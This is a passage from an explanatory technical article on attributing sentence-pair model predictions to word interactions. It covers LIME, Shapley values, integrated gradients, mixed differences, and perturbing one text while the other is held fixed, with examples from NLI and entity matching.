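# Explaining sentence-pair models: attributing a prediction to interactions between two texts

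## Models that compare two texts, and how attribution works

A sentence-pair model is a language model that takes two texts and returns one label or score for the pair. Search engines use such models to judge how well a document answers a query, and fact-checking systems use them to compare a claim with evidence. The label or score doesn't show which words in one text the model matched with which words in the other, so an explanation has to recover those matches.

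### The tasks

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true or false. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 such pairs. The premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses from the captions alone. A sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both describe the same boat. Annotators can assume that it is the same boat because each pair describes one scene.

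The running example from here on has the premise "a man playing an electric guitar on stage" and the hypothesis "a man playing banjo on the floor", and its label is contradiction. In *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2021) took this pair from e-SNLI, a version of the SNLI corpus with human explanations, and used it to compare explanation methods on a model that had predicted the label correctly.

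Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. Another pair in the work of Chen and colleagues, from the question site Quora, is "why are vikings portrayed wearing horned helmets?" and "why did vikings have horns on their helmets?", which are labeled as paraphrases. Semantic textual similarity grades how close two texts are in meaning instead of giving a yes or no. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) used a scale from 0, for no overlap in meaning, to 5, for equivalence. "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" score 5, although they share almost no content words. "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" score only 2.

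Fact checking against evidence resembles inference, except that the system must first find the premise. For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote 185,445 claims from Wikipedia and marked each as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". This verdict depends on the match between the two mentions of Kauai and the conflict between Fiji and Hawaii. The second text can also be longer than one sentence, since about 17% of the claims need evidence from several sentences together.

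Reranking is a step in search. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a fast retriever pulls several hundred or thousand candidates from a large collection and a slower, more accurate model then scores each candidate against the query. For the query "computer", a good reranker gives a high score to a document about a "PC" even if the word "computer" never appears in it.

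### Where the two texts meet

Most sentence-pair models use one of three designs, which differ in how early a word in one text can affect how the model processes a word in the other.

A joint encoder, or cross-encoder, reads both texts as one sequence. For the running example the sequence consists of a start marker, the eight words about the guitar, a separator marker and the seven words about the banjo. (Real models split some words into smaller units called tokens; here one word counts as one token.) Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers. In BERT, the pre-trained encoder behind much of this literature, the vectors then pass through 12 or 24 layers. In every layer a step called attention updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, and the model computes the weights from the vectors themselves. So "banjo" can draw on "guitar" in the very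 first layer, and that is where the two texts meet. At the end, a small classifier takes the final vector $h$ of the start marker and turns it into probabilities for the three labels:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned weights and softmax rescales the results so that they are positive and add up to one.

This design is accurate but slow, because the model cannot process either text until it has both. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) calculated in *Sentence-BERT* that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences would take BERT about 65 hours on one graphics processor, since each of the 49,995,000 possible pairs needs its own run. The running time is acceptable for short lists of candidates. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for practitioners, treats joint encoders as a mature choice for production search and cites a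 large-scale deployment at Walmart.

Sentence-BERT is a dual encoder, and a Siamese one, since the same network handles both texts. The network processes each sentence separately, and the model averages the sentence's token vectors into a single vector, $u$ for the guitar sentence and $v$ for the banjo sentence. To grade similarity, the model computes the cosine of $u$ and $v$. To choose among labels during training, it feeds $u$, $v$ and the absolute difference $|u-v|$ to a classifier. The model combines the two texts only in this last step, after averaging has merged the vectors for "guitar" and "banjo" into their sentence vectors. Each sentence needs just one run through the network, so encoding the 10,000 sentences takes about 5 seconds, and comparing all the vectors adds roughly a hundredth of a second.

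Encoding the two texts separately can reduce accuracy. Reimers and Gurevych tested both designs on pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. When training covered all three topics, the two designs performed almost equally well. When the test topic was absent from training, the rank correlation with human ratings (where 100 is perfect) was 57.2 for the smaller joint encoder and 50.7 for the dual encoder of the same size. They attributed the gap to attention, which lets the joint encoder compare the two sentences word by word. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits how the two designs work.

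Late interaction falls in between. *ColBERT* (Khattab and Zaharia, 2020) introduced a search model that also encodes the query and document separately, but keeps one vector per token instead of averaging them. The running pair produces eight vectors for one text and seven for the other, which gives 56 similarities between a word of the first text and a word of the second. Each query vector keeps only its best match, and the score is the sum of those best matches. The texts are compared only after encoding, as in a dual encoder, but word by word. The best match for "guitar" may well be "banjo", but ColBERT would count that match towards relevance, and its score cannot express that the two instruments exclude each other.

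A chat model that receives both texts in one prompt also reads them jointly. Most chat models are decoder-only, however, and Xu and colleagues explain that this restricts attention so that each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the guitar sentence comes first, "banjo" can draw on "guitar" but not the reverse. Only the positions after both texts, where the model produces its answer, can draw on both in full. The order of the texts can therefore affect how the model compares them.

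### Four ways to score single words

An attribution is a number that measures how much a part of the input contributed to one prediction. Let $f(x)$ be the output to explain, here the probability of contradiction for the pair $x$, and number the words of both texts from 1 to 15. The single-word score $a_i$ is the attribution of word $i$ by itself. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists several families of methods that produce such scores, four of which have become standard.

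To compare them, suppose the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 for the full pair, and 0.3 when "guitar", "banjo" or both are missing. The other thirteen words always stay.

**Removing a word.** The simplest procedure takes out one word, runs the model again and records the drop:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the pair without word $i$. Fifteen words need sixteen runs. In the invented case "guitar" scores 0.6 and so does "banjo", which makes 1.2 in total, although the two words together raised the probability by only 0.6. The method has counted the same rise twice. It can also miss a rise altogether. If "stage" and "floor" were each enough to produce the label, removing either one would change nothing, and both would score zero. There is a practical worry as well. Deletion leaves stumps such as "a man playing an electric on stage", and the probability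 may drop because the text is odd and not because the word mattered. For this reason many implementations put a mask or padding token in the gap instead.

**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed this method in 2016. It replaces the model, in the neighbourhood of one input, with a linear formula that a person can read. The procedure generates many versions of the pair with random words missing and describes each version by a list $z$ of ones (word present) and zeros (word absent). It runs the model on all of them, then picks the weights $w$ that make

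$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\Big(f(x_z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

as small as possible, usually with an added penalty that keeps the number of words in the formula low. Here $x_z$ is the version that $z$ describes, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to versions close to the original. The weight $w_i$ is the score of word $i$. On the four possible versions of the invented case, with equal weighting, LIME gives 0.3 to each instrument. The fitted formula is wrong by 0.15 on every one of the four versions, though, since no sum of two separate terms can reproduce a jump that needs both words.

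**Shapley values.** Lloyd Shapley devised these in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. With words as players, imagine adding them to an empty input one at a time and noting how much the output changes when word $i$ arrives. The change depends on which words are already there, so the Shapley value is its average over all possible orders of arrival:

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big)$$

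where $N$ is the set of all $n$ words, $S$ runs through the sets of words that do not contain $i$, and $f(S)$ is the output with only the words in $S$ present. In the invented case "guitar" adds nothing if it arrives before "banjo" and 0.6 if it arrives after, so its value is 0.3, and the same goes for "banjo". The double counting has gone. The trouble is the number of sets: fifteen words have 32,768 subsets, and every further word doubles the figure. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, makes the computation affordable by estimating the values from a sample of subsets, with a weighted linear fit much like LIME's.

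**Integrated gradients.** The three methods above need only the model's outputs. This one, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan in 2017, also needs access to its internals. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input vector moves slightly. At the actual input it can mislead, because a model that is already certain barely reacts to small changes, even in the words that made it certain. Integrated gradients therefore start from an uninformative input $x'$, such as a row of padding tokens, move in a straight line to the real input and add up the gradients on the way:

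$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Both $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are vectors, so the dot product gives one number per word. In practice, programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at a few dozen points on the line. In the invented case, let $g$ and $b$ run from 0 (padding) to 1 (the real word) for the two instruments, and let the model compute $0.3 + 0.6gb$. The gradient for "guitar" is $0.6b$. As $b$ rises from 0 to 1 along with $g$, $b$ averages one half, so "guitar" scores 0.3. The plain gradient at the real input is 0.6 for each word, which counts the interaction twice, as removal does.

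### What the scores add up to

Each of these methods requires a decision about how to represent an absent word. The resulting uninformative input is called the reference input, or baseline, and might replace every word with padding, mask tokens or vectors of zeros. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes integrated gradients as explaining the difference between the prediction for the actual input and the prediction for the reference. A model with three labels also returns three probabilities for pure padding, and these need not be equal. If padding alone gave contradiction a probability of 0.5, the scores for the running example would account only for the rise from 0.5 to 0.9. With a pair of texts, the reference can blank both texts or only one, and the scores explain a different change in the prediction in each case.

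Completeness is the property that the attributions add up to exactly this difference:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Shapley values satisfy completeness by construction, and so do integrated gradients, apart from a small error from replacing the integral with a finite number of points. Word removal does not satisfy it, as the total of 1.2 showed, and LIME does not guarantee it. Completeness makes scores easier to interpret, because a score of 0.3 then means a definite share of the output. But it fixes only the total. In the invented case, scores of 0.3 for "guitar" and 0.3 for "banjo" are complete, but so are scores of 0.6 for "guitar" and 0 for "banjo". Neither pair of scores shows that the output rose only when both words were present. The mixed difference, which is the effect of the two words together minus the effects each has alone, would show this.

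An explanation with a correct total can still be unfaithful or implausible. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how reasonable it looks to people. Almost any reader would accept "guitar" and "banjo" as the reason for the contradiction. If the model had based its prediction on "stage" and "floor" instead, that explanation would be plausible but unfaithful.

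## Why one score per word is not enough

Single-word scores leave out which word of one text the model matched with which word of the other, even when every score is exact and the total is right. A four-word example shows this.

### Two models with identical scores

Let text A consist of the words $a_1$ and $a_2$, and text B of $b_1$ and $b_2$. Each symbol equals 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. Model 1 gives one point if $a_1$ and $b_1$ are both present and another if $a_2$ and $b_2$ are. Model 2 pairs the words the other way round:

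$$f_1 = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 \qquad\qquad f_2 = a_1b_2 + a_2b_1$$

With all four words in place, both models return 2. The Shapley value of $a_1$ in Model 1 is the average increase in output when $a_1$ is added, taken over all orders of adding the words. Adding $a_1$ raises the output by 1 if $b_1$ is already there and by 0 otherwise. Since $b_1$ comes before $a_1$ in half of all orders, the value is 0.5. The same reasoning applies to the other three words and, with the partners exchanged, to Model 2. All eight Shapley values are 0.5, so the two models cannot be distinguished by them.

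The other standard methods do no better. Removing any one word lowers the output by 1 point in either model. LIME, fitted with equal weights to all sixteen versions of the input, gives every word 0.5, and so do integrated gradients that start from the empty input. More samples would not help, because the four words have interchangeable roles within each model. A method that gives equal scores to words with equal roles must score all four alike, and if it also satisfies completeness, each score must be a quarter of 2, or 0.5.

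*Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) uses the pair "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", in which "women" conflicts with "men" and "running" with "walking". High scores on these four words would fit a model that compared the words this way, but they would fit equally well if the model had paired "women" with "walking" and "running" with "men". In that case the model would have reached the right label for a bad reason, and a user would want to know.

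### The mixed difference

What separates the two models is how the words act together, and the mixed difference measures this. For two words $i$ and $j$ it is

$$\Delta_{ij} = v(i,j) - v(i) - v(j) + v(\text{none})$$

where $v$ is the model's output with only the listed words present. For $a_1$ and $b_1$ in Model 1 this gives $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. For $a_1$ and $b_2$ all four terms are 0, and so is the result. The full set of cross-text pairs looks like this:

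| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ and $b_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $a_1$ and $b_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $a_2$ and $b_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $a_2$ and $b_2$ | 1 | 0 |

Pairs within one text, such as $a_1$ and $a_2$, have a mixed difference of 0 in both models.

The table also explains why the two models have the same single-word scores. Shapley values split each entry evenly between its two words, so the value of $a_1$ is half the sum of its two entries, which is half of $1 + 0$ in Model 1 and half of $0 + 1$ in Model 2. The single-word scores preserve only these totals, which can be the same for very different tables. The scores lose more information as the texts get longer. For example, the guitar and banjo sentences have 56 cross-text pairs but only 15 single-word scores.

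Word scores can be ambiguous even for a single match. In the earlier invented case, "guitar" and "banjo" had Shapley values of 0.3 each, although the prediction rose only when both words were present. A model that starts from the same 0.3 and adds 0.3 for each word independently would give the same Shapley values. With the other thirteen words left in place, the mixed difference is $0.9 - 0.3 - 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$ for the first model and $0.9 - 0.6 - 0.6 + 0.3 = 0$ for the second.

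The mixed difference can also be negative. If "stage" or "floor" alone raised the probability from 0.3 to 0.9, and both together also gave 0.9, the result would be $0.9 - 0.9 - 0.9 + 0.3 = -0.6$, which means that the two words duplicate each other's effect.

In the four-word case, the result doesn't depend on which other words are present. With $a_2$ and $b_2$ left in, the calculation for $a_1$ and $b_1$ in Model 1 becomes $2 - 1 - 1 + 1$, which is still 1. In a real network the result usually depends on the other words, so interaction indices average the mixed difference over many contexts.

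### Dual encoders have nothing but interactions

Model 1 is in fact a very small dual encoder. It turns text A into the vector $(a_1, a_2)$ and text B into $(b_1, b_2)$ and takes their dot product. Model 2 does the same but swaps the two entries of the second vector. A full-sized dual encoder computes its score in the same way:

$$s = u \cdot v = \sum_k u_k v_k$$

The vector $u$ depends only on the first text and $v$ only on the second, so each term of the sum multiplies a number from one text by a number from the other. The cosine has the same property, since it only divides each vector by its length.

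Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, worked out what this means for the input features. If the encoder just multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the score of inputs $x$ and $x'$ splits exactly into pairs:

$$s = \sum_{i,j} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_i x'_j$$

where $W_i$ is the column of $W$ that belongs to feature $i$. There is no term with $x_i$ alone and none with $x'_j$ alone. The result carries over to deep networks whose output doubles whenever the input doubles. Eberle and colleagues expanded the score of such a network around a reference close to zero, and the constant term and all the single-feature terms vanished.

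Transformers do not scale in this way, but there is a more general argument. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, start from a mixed difference in which whole inputs take the place of single words:

$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

The inputs are $a$ and $b$, and $r_a$ and $r_b$ are their uninformative references. If a reference scores about zero against anything, the last three terms drop out and only $f(a,b)$ remains, so the whole similarity score is interaction. In a joint encoder, by contrast, part of the output may come from one text alone, and a single-word score can describe that part without loss.

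Opitz and colleagues conclude that methods that score one feature at a time are not enough for similarity models. These methods still work if the second text is held fixed, because the similarity score is then a function of the first text alone, and Shapley values or integrated gradients can divide it among that text's words. But the resulting scores don't show which words of the second text were involved. In an example from *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023), scores for word pairs indicate that a sentence encoder matched "not ... good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other. A high score for "good" alone would suggest that the encoder had found praise in both sentences.

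### Methods that look only at neighbouring words

Single-word scores also proved too limited in sentiment analysis, so researchers built methods that detect interactions, but most of these methods look for them between neighbouring parts of the text. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) presents one such method, HEDGE. It starts with the whole text, splits it in two where the parts interact most weakly, and keeps splitting until only single words remain. It measures the interaction between two pieces as their mixed difference, averaged over the presence and absence of other pieces. Trying every combination of other pieces would take too many runs, so HEDGE uses only the nearest ones, assuming that words interact most strongly with their neighbours.

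Grouping only adjacent words is reasonable for a film review. In "a waste of good performance", HEDGE identifies "waste of good" as the most important phrase, which explains why the model classified a review containing "good" as negative. All of the HEDGE paper's tests used film reviews. A related method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), starts from single words and also merges only adjacent pieces, according to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022).

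The assumption fails with two texts. In the running example, the shortest unbroken stretch that contains both instruments is "guitar on stage a man playing banjo". A tree of adjacent phrases can't group "guitar" and "banjo" without the five words between them, so their match can't be separated from the rest of a large block near the top of the tree.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, call this restriction the connecting rule and give a real example of the failure from MultiNLI, an inference corpus with more varied sources than photo captions. The premise describes a buffet as "available", the hypothesis uses the words "has a", and BERT predicts entailment. Under the connecting rule, "available" and "has a" are in the same cluster only once it covers the whole input, whereas without the rule they are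 grouped early.

Ju and colleagues compared versions of their own method with and without the rule, on film reviews and on 1,000 MultiNLI pairs. They removed the words that each version ranked highest and measured how quickly BERT's accuracy fell. It fell faster without the rule on both datasets and at every proportion of removed words. They also measured the average drop in the predicted label's probability after removing the top 10% or 20% of words. The drop was 62.8 percentage points for their method, 56.2 for LIME, 54.7 for HEDGE and 47.9 for ACD. HEDGE and ACD, which build trees of adjacent phrases, thus did worse than LIME, which scores single words. Removing words only tests whether a method picks influential ones, so it does not prove that the model combined the words in each cluster. Without the rule, the number of candidate pairs also grows with the square of the number of words.

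### Four explanations of one prediction

Chen and colleagues applied four single-word methods to the guitar and banjo pair. The model was a small network older than BERT, which uses attention to align the words of the two sentences. Besides LIME, they used:

- an information-bottleneck method (IBA), which adds noise to the words' representations and finds out where the prediction can least tolerate it;
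- L2X, which trains a second network to select the words that carry most information about the output;
- IMASK, which learns a separate mask for each word.

They then highlighted the four highest-scoring words from each method. LIME and IBA mostly marked words in the first sentence and missed "banjo" and "floor". L2X mostly marked words in the second sentence and missed "guitar". IMASK marked both instruments, but its other two words were "man" and "a", which appear in both sentences and have no obvious bearing on the contradiction.

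A reader who saw only LIME's highlights would think the prediction rested on the first sentence, and a reader who saw only L2X's would think it rested on the second. The methods may disagree because each has its own rule for dividing the credit when an effect needs two words. They also differ in other ways, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Even IMASK, which highlighted the right two words, left the reader to guess that they belonged together.

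The results for the second example, about the vikings, were similar. LIME marked "helmets", which appears in both questions. IBA and IMASK both gave a high score to a question mark, and none of the four methods captured both "horned" and "horns". Chen and colleagues chose these examples to introduce their own remedy, group masks, which select related words from both sentences together. The examples show that the failure occurs but provide little evidence of how often.

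### When single-word scores are enough

If a model's output depends only on the second text, adding or removing a word of the first text doesn't change it, so every cross-text mixed difference is zero. Single-word scores then lose no information about the relation between the texts, because the model doesn't use that relation.

This could well happen with inference data. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model on hypotheses without their premises. On six of ten datasets, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, the photo-caption corpus behind the running example, its accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for that baseline. Hypotheses alone can help predict the label because crowd workers who had to write a false statement about a photo often used "nobody" or "sleeping", and a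 classifier can learn to link those words to the contradiction label. These patterns are called annotation artifacts, a term from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018).

Newer data have the same problem. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral write hypotheses from the instructions given to the SNLI workers. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the new data, compared with 72% on SNLI. In GPT-4's hypotheses, "swimming" signals contradiction, as "sleeping" does in SNLI. It appeared more than 16,000 times in the training set, and 92% of those uses were in contradictions.

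These results show that a model could ignore the premise, but they don't establish whether a model that sees both texts does so. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took pairs whose label a simple model could guess and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a green field but follows from one set in the Sahara. RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, got between 76% and 90% of the edited SNLI pairs right for five of the six kinds of label change, and 42% for the sixth, from neutral to entailment. So the model did use the premise in most cases, even though its training data was full of shortcuts.

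A model may still rely on the hypothesis when the premise offers no help. With uninformative premises, *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports a gap of 23.3 percentage points between RoBERTa's accuracy on hypotheses that give the label away and on those that do not. How much such a shortcut helps also depends on the strength of the model. In the benchmark *JustLogic* (2025), the task is to decide whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given some premises, and a rule that uses only the statement can identify the uncertain cases with 84.6% accuracy. This shortcut raised the scores of weaker models considerably but barely raised that of GPT-5.5, the strongest. On items where the shortcut could not help, GPT-5.5's lead over Llama 3 70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points.

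A simple test can show which situation applies. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced the premise with one from a random other pair and counted how often the prediction changed. They used only pairs for which the model had originally predicted some relation, since two unrelated texts should have none. Models trained on MultiNLI changed their answer in 47% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. For models trained on RTE, a smaller inference dataset, the range was 97% to 100%. GPT-3 changed its answer on 93% of MultiNLI pairs when prompted with no worked examples, but on only 62% with three sets of them, even though its accuracy was higher.

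The same swap works for a single prediction. If the model still predicts "contradiction" with several random premises, the hypothesis was probably enough, and single-word scores on the hypothesis will explain the label. The check works badly for the running example, which comes from SNLI. Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out because its captions are so alike that a random premise often does contradict the hypothesis. For example, a premise about a man riding a horse contradicts the hypothesis that a man is playing banjo on the floor. A model that only counted shared words would change its answer after nearly every swap, so a changed answer can show that a model uses both texts but not how it compares them.

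Single-word scores can also be enough when the user only wants to know which words matter. Someone who needs to shorten a document without changing its rank, or to check whether a name or a date influenced a prediction, has no use for 56 pair scores. Simpler methods are competitive at this task. Chen and colleagues measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell when they removed each method's top words. For the small attention network, the single-word method IBA beat their group masks on two of four datasets, with average drops of 0.104 and 0.109, compared with 0.095 and 0.091 for the group masks. For BERT, the group masks did better on all four.

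When one text is a single word, one score for each word of the other text is enough. If the query is "computer" and is held fixed, each word of the document has only one possible partner, so the score for "PC" already describes the match between "PC" and "computer".

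## Scoring the words of one text while the other is held fixed

The simplest fix is to perturb only one text at a time. A program removes words from text A while text B stays whole, scores the words of A, and then repeats this with the roles swapped. The result is still one number per word, but each number now measures what the word contributes when the model can compare it with the whole of the other text.

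### The procedure

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the probability of contradiction, and leave B exactly as it is.
2. Make versions of A with some of its words missing.
3. Run the model on each version together with the full B.
4. Compute a score for each word of A from the outputs, using single removals, LIME or Shapley values.
5. Restore A and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the words of B.

Integrated gradients also work, as long as only A's vectors start from padding. Scoring the texts separately takes less computation than scoring them together. The guitar sentence has 8 words and the banjo sentence has 7, so exact Shapley values need 256 model runs for the first and 128 for the second, instead of 32,768 for both together.

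Step 2 does not specify what should replace the removed word. Closing the gap is easy, but in a joint encoder it shifts every later word one position earlier, including all the words of the second text if the gap is in the first, so B is no longer quite fixed. A mask or padding token preserves the positions, but the token itself may affect the prediction. Substituting another word keeps the text fluent but introduces a new meaning. None of these options is right for every model, so it is worth checking whether the ranking of the words changes with the option used.

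In the four-word example, Model 1 computes $a_1b_1 + a_2b_2$. When B is kept whole, $b_1$ and $b_2$ both equal 1, so the model computes $a_1 + a_2$, and all the standard methods give $a_1$ and $a_2$ a score of 1 each. When A is kept whole instead, $b_1$ and $b_2$ also score 1 each. LIME's linear formula fits perfectly in both cases, whereas its formula for all four words at once was off by 0.5 on eight of the sixteen versions.

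Each list adds up to 2, the model's entire output. Adding the lists together would give 4, because both account for the same two points. With a method that satisfies completeness, the totals are

$$\sum_i s(a_i) = f(A,B) - f(\varnothing,B) \qquad\qquad \sum_j s(b_j) = f(A,B) - f(A,\varnothing)$$

where $s$ is the score of a word and $\varnothing$ is a blank text. These totals need not be equal. If the hypothesis alone already gave contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the full pair gave 0.9, the premise words would have only 0.1 to share, while the hypothesis words might share much more. A low score in one list and a high score in the other are therefore not directly comparable.

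### Early tests on inference

Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, ran LIME and Anchors separately on the premise and the hypothesis, holding the other sentence fixed each time. Anchors replaces words at random and looks for a small set of words that preserves the prediction as long as they stay. Their model was a pre-BERT recurrent network with attention between the two sentences and an accuracy of about 81%. They also tried a method that needed less computation, marking every word whose attention weight exceeded a threshold.

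They compared the marked words with the words people had highlighted in e-SNLI. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, combines precision (the share of marked words that people had highlighted) with recall (the share of highlighted words that the method marked).

| Method | F1, premise | F1, hypothesis | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 53.7 | 61.6 | 64 |
| Anchors | 27.1 | 58.0 | 10 |
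| Attention above a threshold | 19.6 | 39.9 | 0.01 |
| Network trained on human highlights | 55.7 | 65.4 | 0.02 |

Extra training terms that pushed the attention towards fewer words raised its hypothesis score to 57.8, but its premise score only to 22.2.

A trivial rule that marks every word would score about 31 on the premise and 52 on the hypothesis, because people had highlighted 18.5% of the premise words and 35.2% of the hypothesis words. Anchors and attention scored lower than this on the premise, and LIME scored only about ten points higher on the hypothesis. The test also measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The network trained on human highlights scored best, but it tended to mark words that are common in highlights, such as "man" and "dog", instead of the words that decided the particular pair.

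An ordinary score doesn't show whether a word matters because it agrees with the other text or because it clashes with it. *Explaining Text Matching on Neural Natural Language Inference* (Kim, Jang and Allan, 2020) therefore gives each word separate scores for match, mismatch and conflict. Matches are hypothesis words whose meaning the premise implies, along with the premise words needed for that inference. Mismatches are hypothesis words that the premise doesn't support, such as "about sports" when the premise mentions only an enjoyable talk. Conflicts are words that contradict each other, such as "differ" in one sentence and "same" in the other.

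Kim and colleagues trained BERT to produce these scores without any human tags. For each training pair, they made 20 copies, deleted a random run of consecutive words from each, closed the gap and padded the end. For the conflict tag, they picked the copy in which the probability of contradiction fell most, with a penalty for deleting more than three tokens, and used the deleted words as the training label. They did the same with the probability of entailment for the match tag and the probability of neutral for the mismatch tag. The deletions could fall in either sentence, so the method does not strictly hold one text fixed, although a short run usually falls within only one sentence.

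On 600 hand-tagged MultiNLI pairs per tag, the new method's top-ranked word was correct for 75.0% of conflict pairs, 81.7% of mismatch pairs and 96.5% of match pairs. LIME reached 63.7%, 73.5% and 90.5%, and needed 5,000 runs of the model per pair instead of one. The plain gradient, which takes only slightly more compute than the new method, came close on conflict (70.5%) and mismatch (79.8%). The new method also beat LIME on e-SNLI, with F1 scores of 60.9 on the premise and 66.0 on the hypothesis. But the hypothesis score comes from a threshold so low that the method found every highlighted word, and about half of the words it marked were wrong.

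A network that learns to explain a model's predictions may also learn which words usually matter in a certain kind of pair, regardless of how the model handled the pair being explained. Kim and colleagues trained a second tagger on the same deletion labels, but started it from plain BERT instead of the inference model. Its accuracy stayed at 96.5% on match but fell to 62.5% on conflict. The match tags seem to depend little on what the inference model had learned.

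### When the texts don't match

Entity matching means deciding whether two database records, such as product listings from two shops, describe the same thing. Many matchers are ordinary sentence-pair models that read the records as text. The clearest reasons for perturbing one record at a time come from research on explaining these matchers.

Baraldi, Del Buono and colleagues (2021), in *Using Landmarks for Explaining Entity Matching Models*, point out that deleting words at random from both records can remove the same word from each. The two deletions then partly cancel out, so the word's importance is hard to judge from the output. Their method, Landmark Explanation, keeps one record fixed as a landmark and runs LIME on the other, then swaps the two records' roles. To test it, they removed a random quarter of the words and compared the model's new output with the output predicted from the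 word scores. For matching records, the predicted label was right more often than with ordinary LIME on all twelve datasets, and the predicted probability was closer on eleven. However, the model they explained was a simple logistic regression.

*LEMON* (Barlaug, 2021) tested the same idea on a small BERT model. It measured whether an explanation points to a change in the records that would flip the decision, and whether that change really flips it. For matching records, explaining the two records separately instead of together raised the result from 0.85 to 0.94, averaged over 13 datasets. The gain was smaller on a test of how well the explanation's scores predicted the effect of random changes. The relative error fell from 0.47 to 0.44 for matches and was practically unchanged for non-matches.

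Removing words explains little about why two records don't match. If the model gives them a match score near zero, the score usually stays near zero whichever words are removed, so every word appears unimportant. For example, if one phone listing says "Blue" and the other gives no color, deleting "Blue" changes the score little because the colors still don't correspond. Gradients have the same weakness because the output is flat around such an input. The score is low because of what the records lack, so adding words is more informative than removing them.

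Landmark Explanation adds the fixed record's words to the other record before deleting words from it. For a digital camera and a leather case, with the camera's record fixed as the landmark, the top words are "leather", "nikon" and "5811". Baraldi and colleagues interpret these as words that would probably have produced a match if the camera's record had contained them too.

LEMON gives each word three possible states: present, absent, or copied into the other record. Because a copied word's effect depends on its position, LEMON tries a sample of positions and keeps the one with the highest match score. It then fits a linear model that gives each word two numbers. The attribution is how much the match score falls when the word is removed, and the attribution potential is how much the score could rise if the other record also contained the word. "Blue" may have an attribution near zero and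 a large potential.

On non-matches, the flip measure was 0.07 for LIME, 0.12 for SHAP (the software package for Shapley values) and 0.02 for integrated gradients, even though Barlaug ran all of them on one record at a time. Landmark Explanation scored 0.42. LEMON scored 0.20 without its copied words, and 0.84 when it copied words but perturbed both records at once. So for non-matches, adding words matters far more than holding one record fixed. *xEM* (2022) roughly reproduced LEMON's performance on one of the datasets.

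Barlaug also showed explanations to 100 people without a technical background, half of them from LIME and half from LEMON, and asked them for a minimal edit that would reverse the decision. For matches, 54% of the edits worked after LIME and 63% after LEMON. For non-matches, the figures were 15% and 49%. LEMON takes longer to run, though one explanation usually still takes only a few seconds.

The same reasoning applies to other sentence-pair models when the score is close to its minimum. If a search model gives an article on gardening a score near zero for the query "computer", deleting words from the article won't explain the score, but inserting "computer" or "PC" might.

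### Marking the parts that differ

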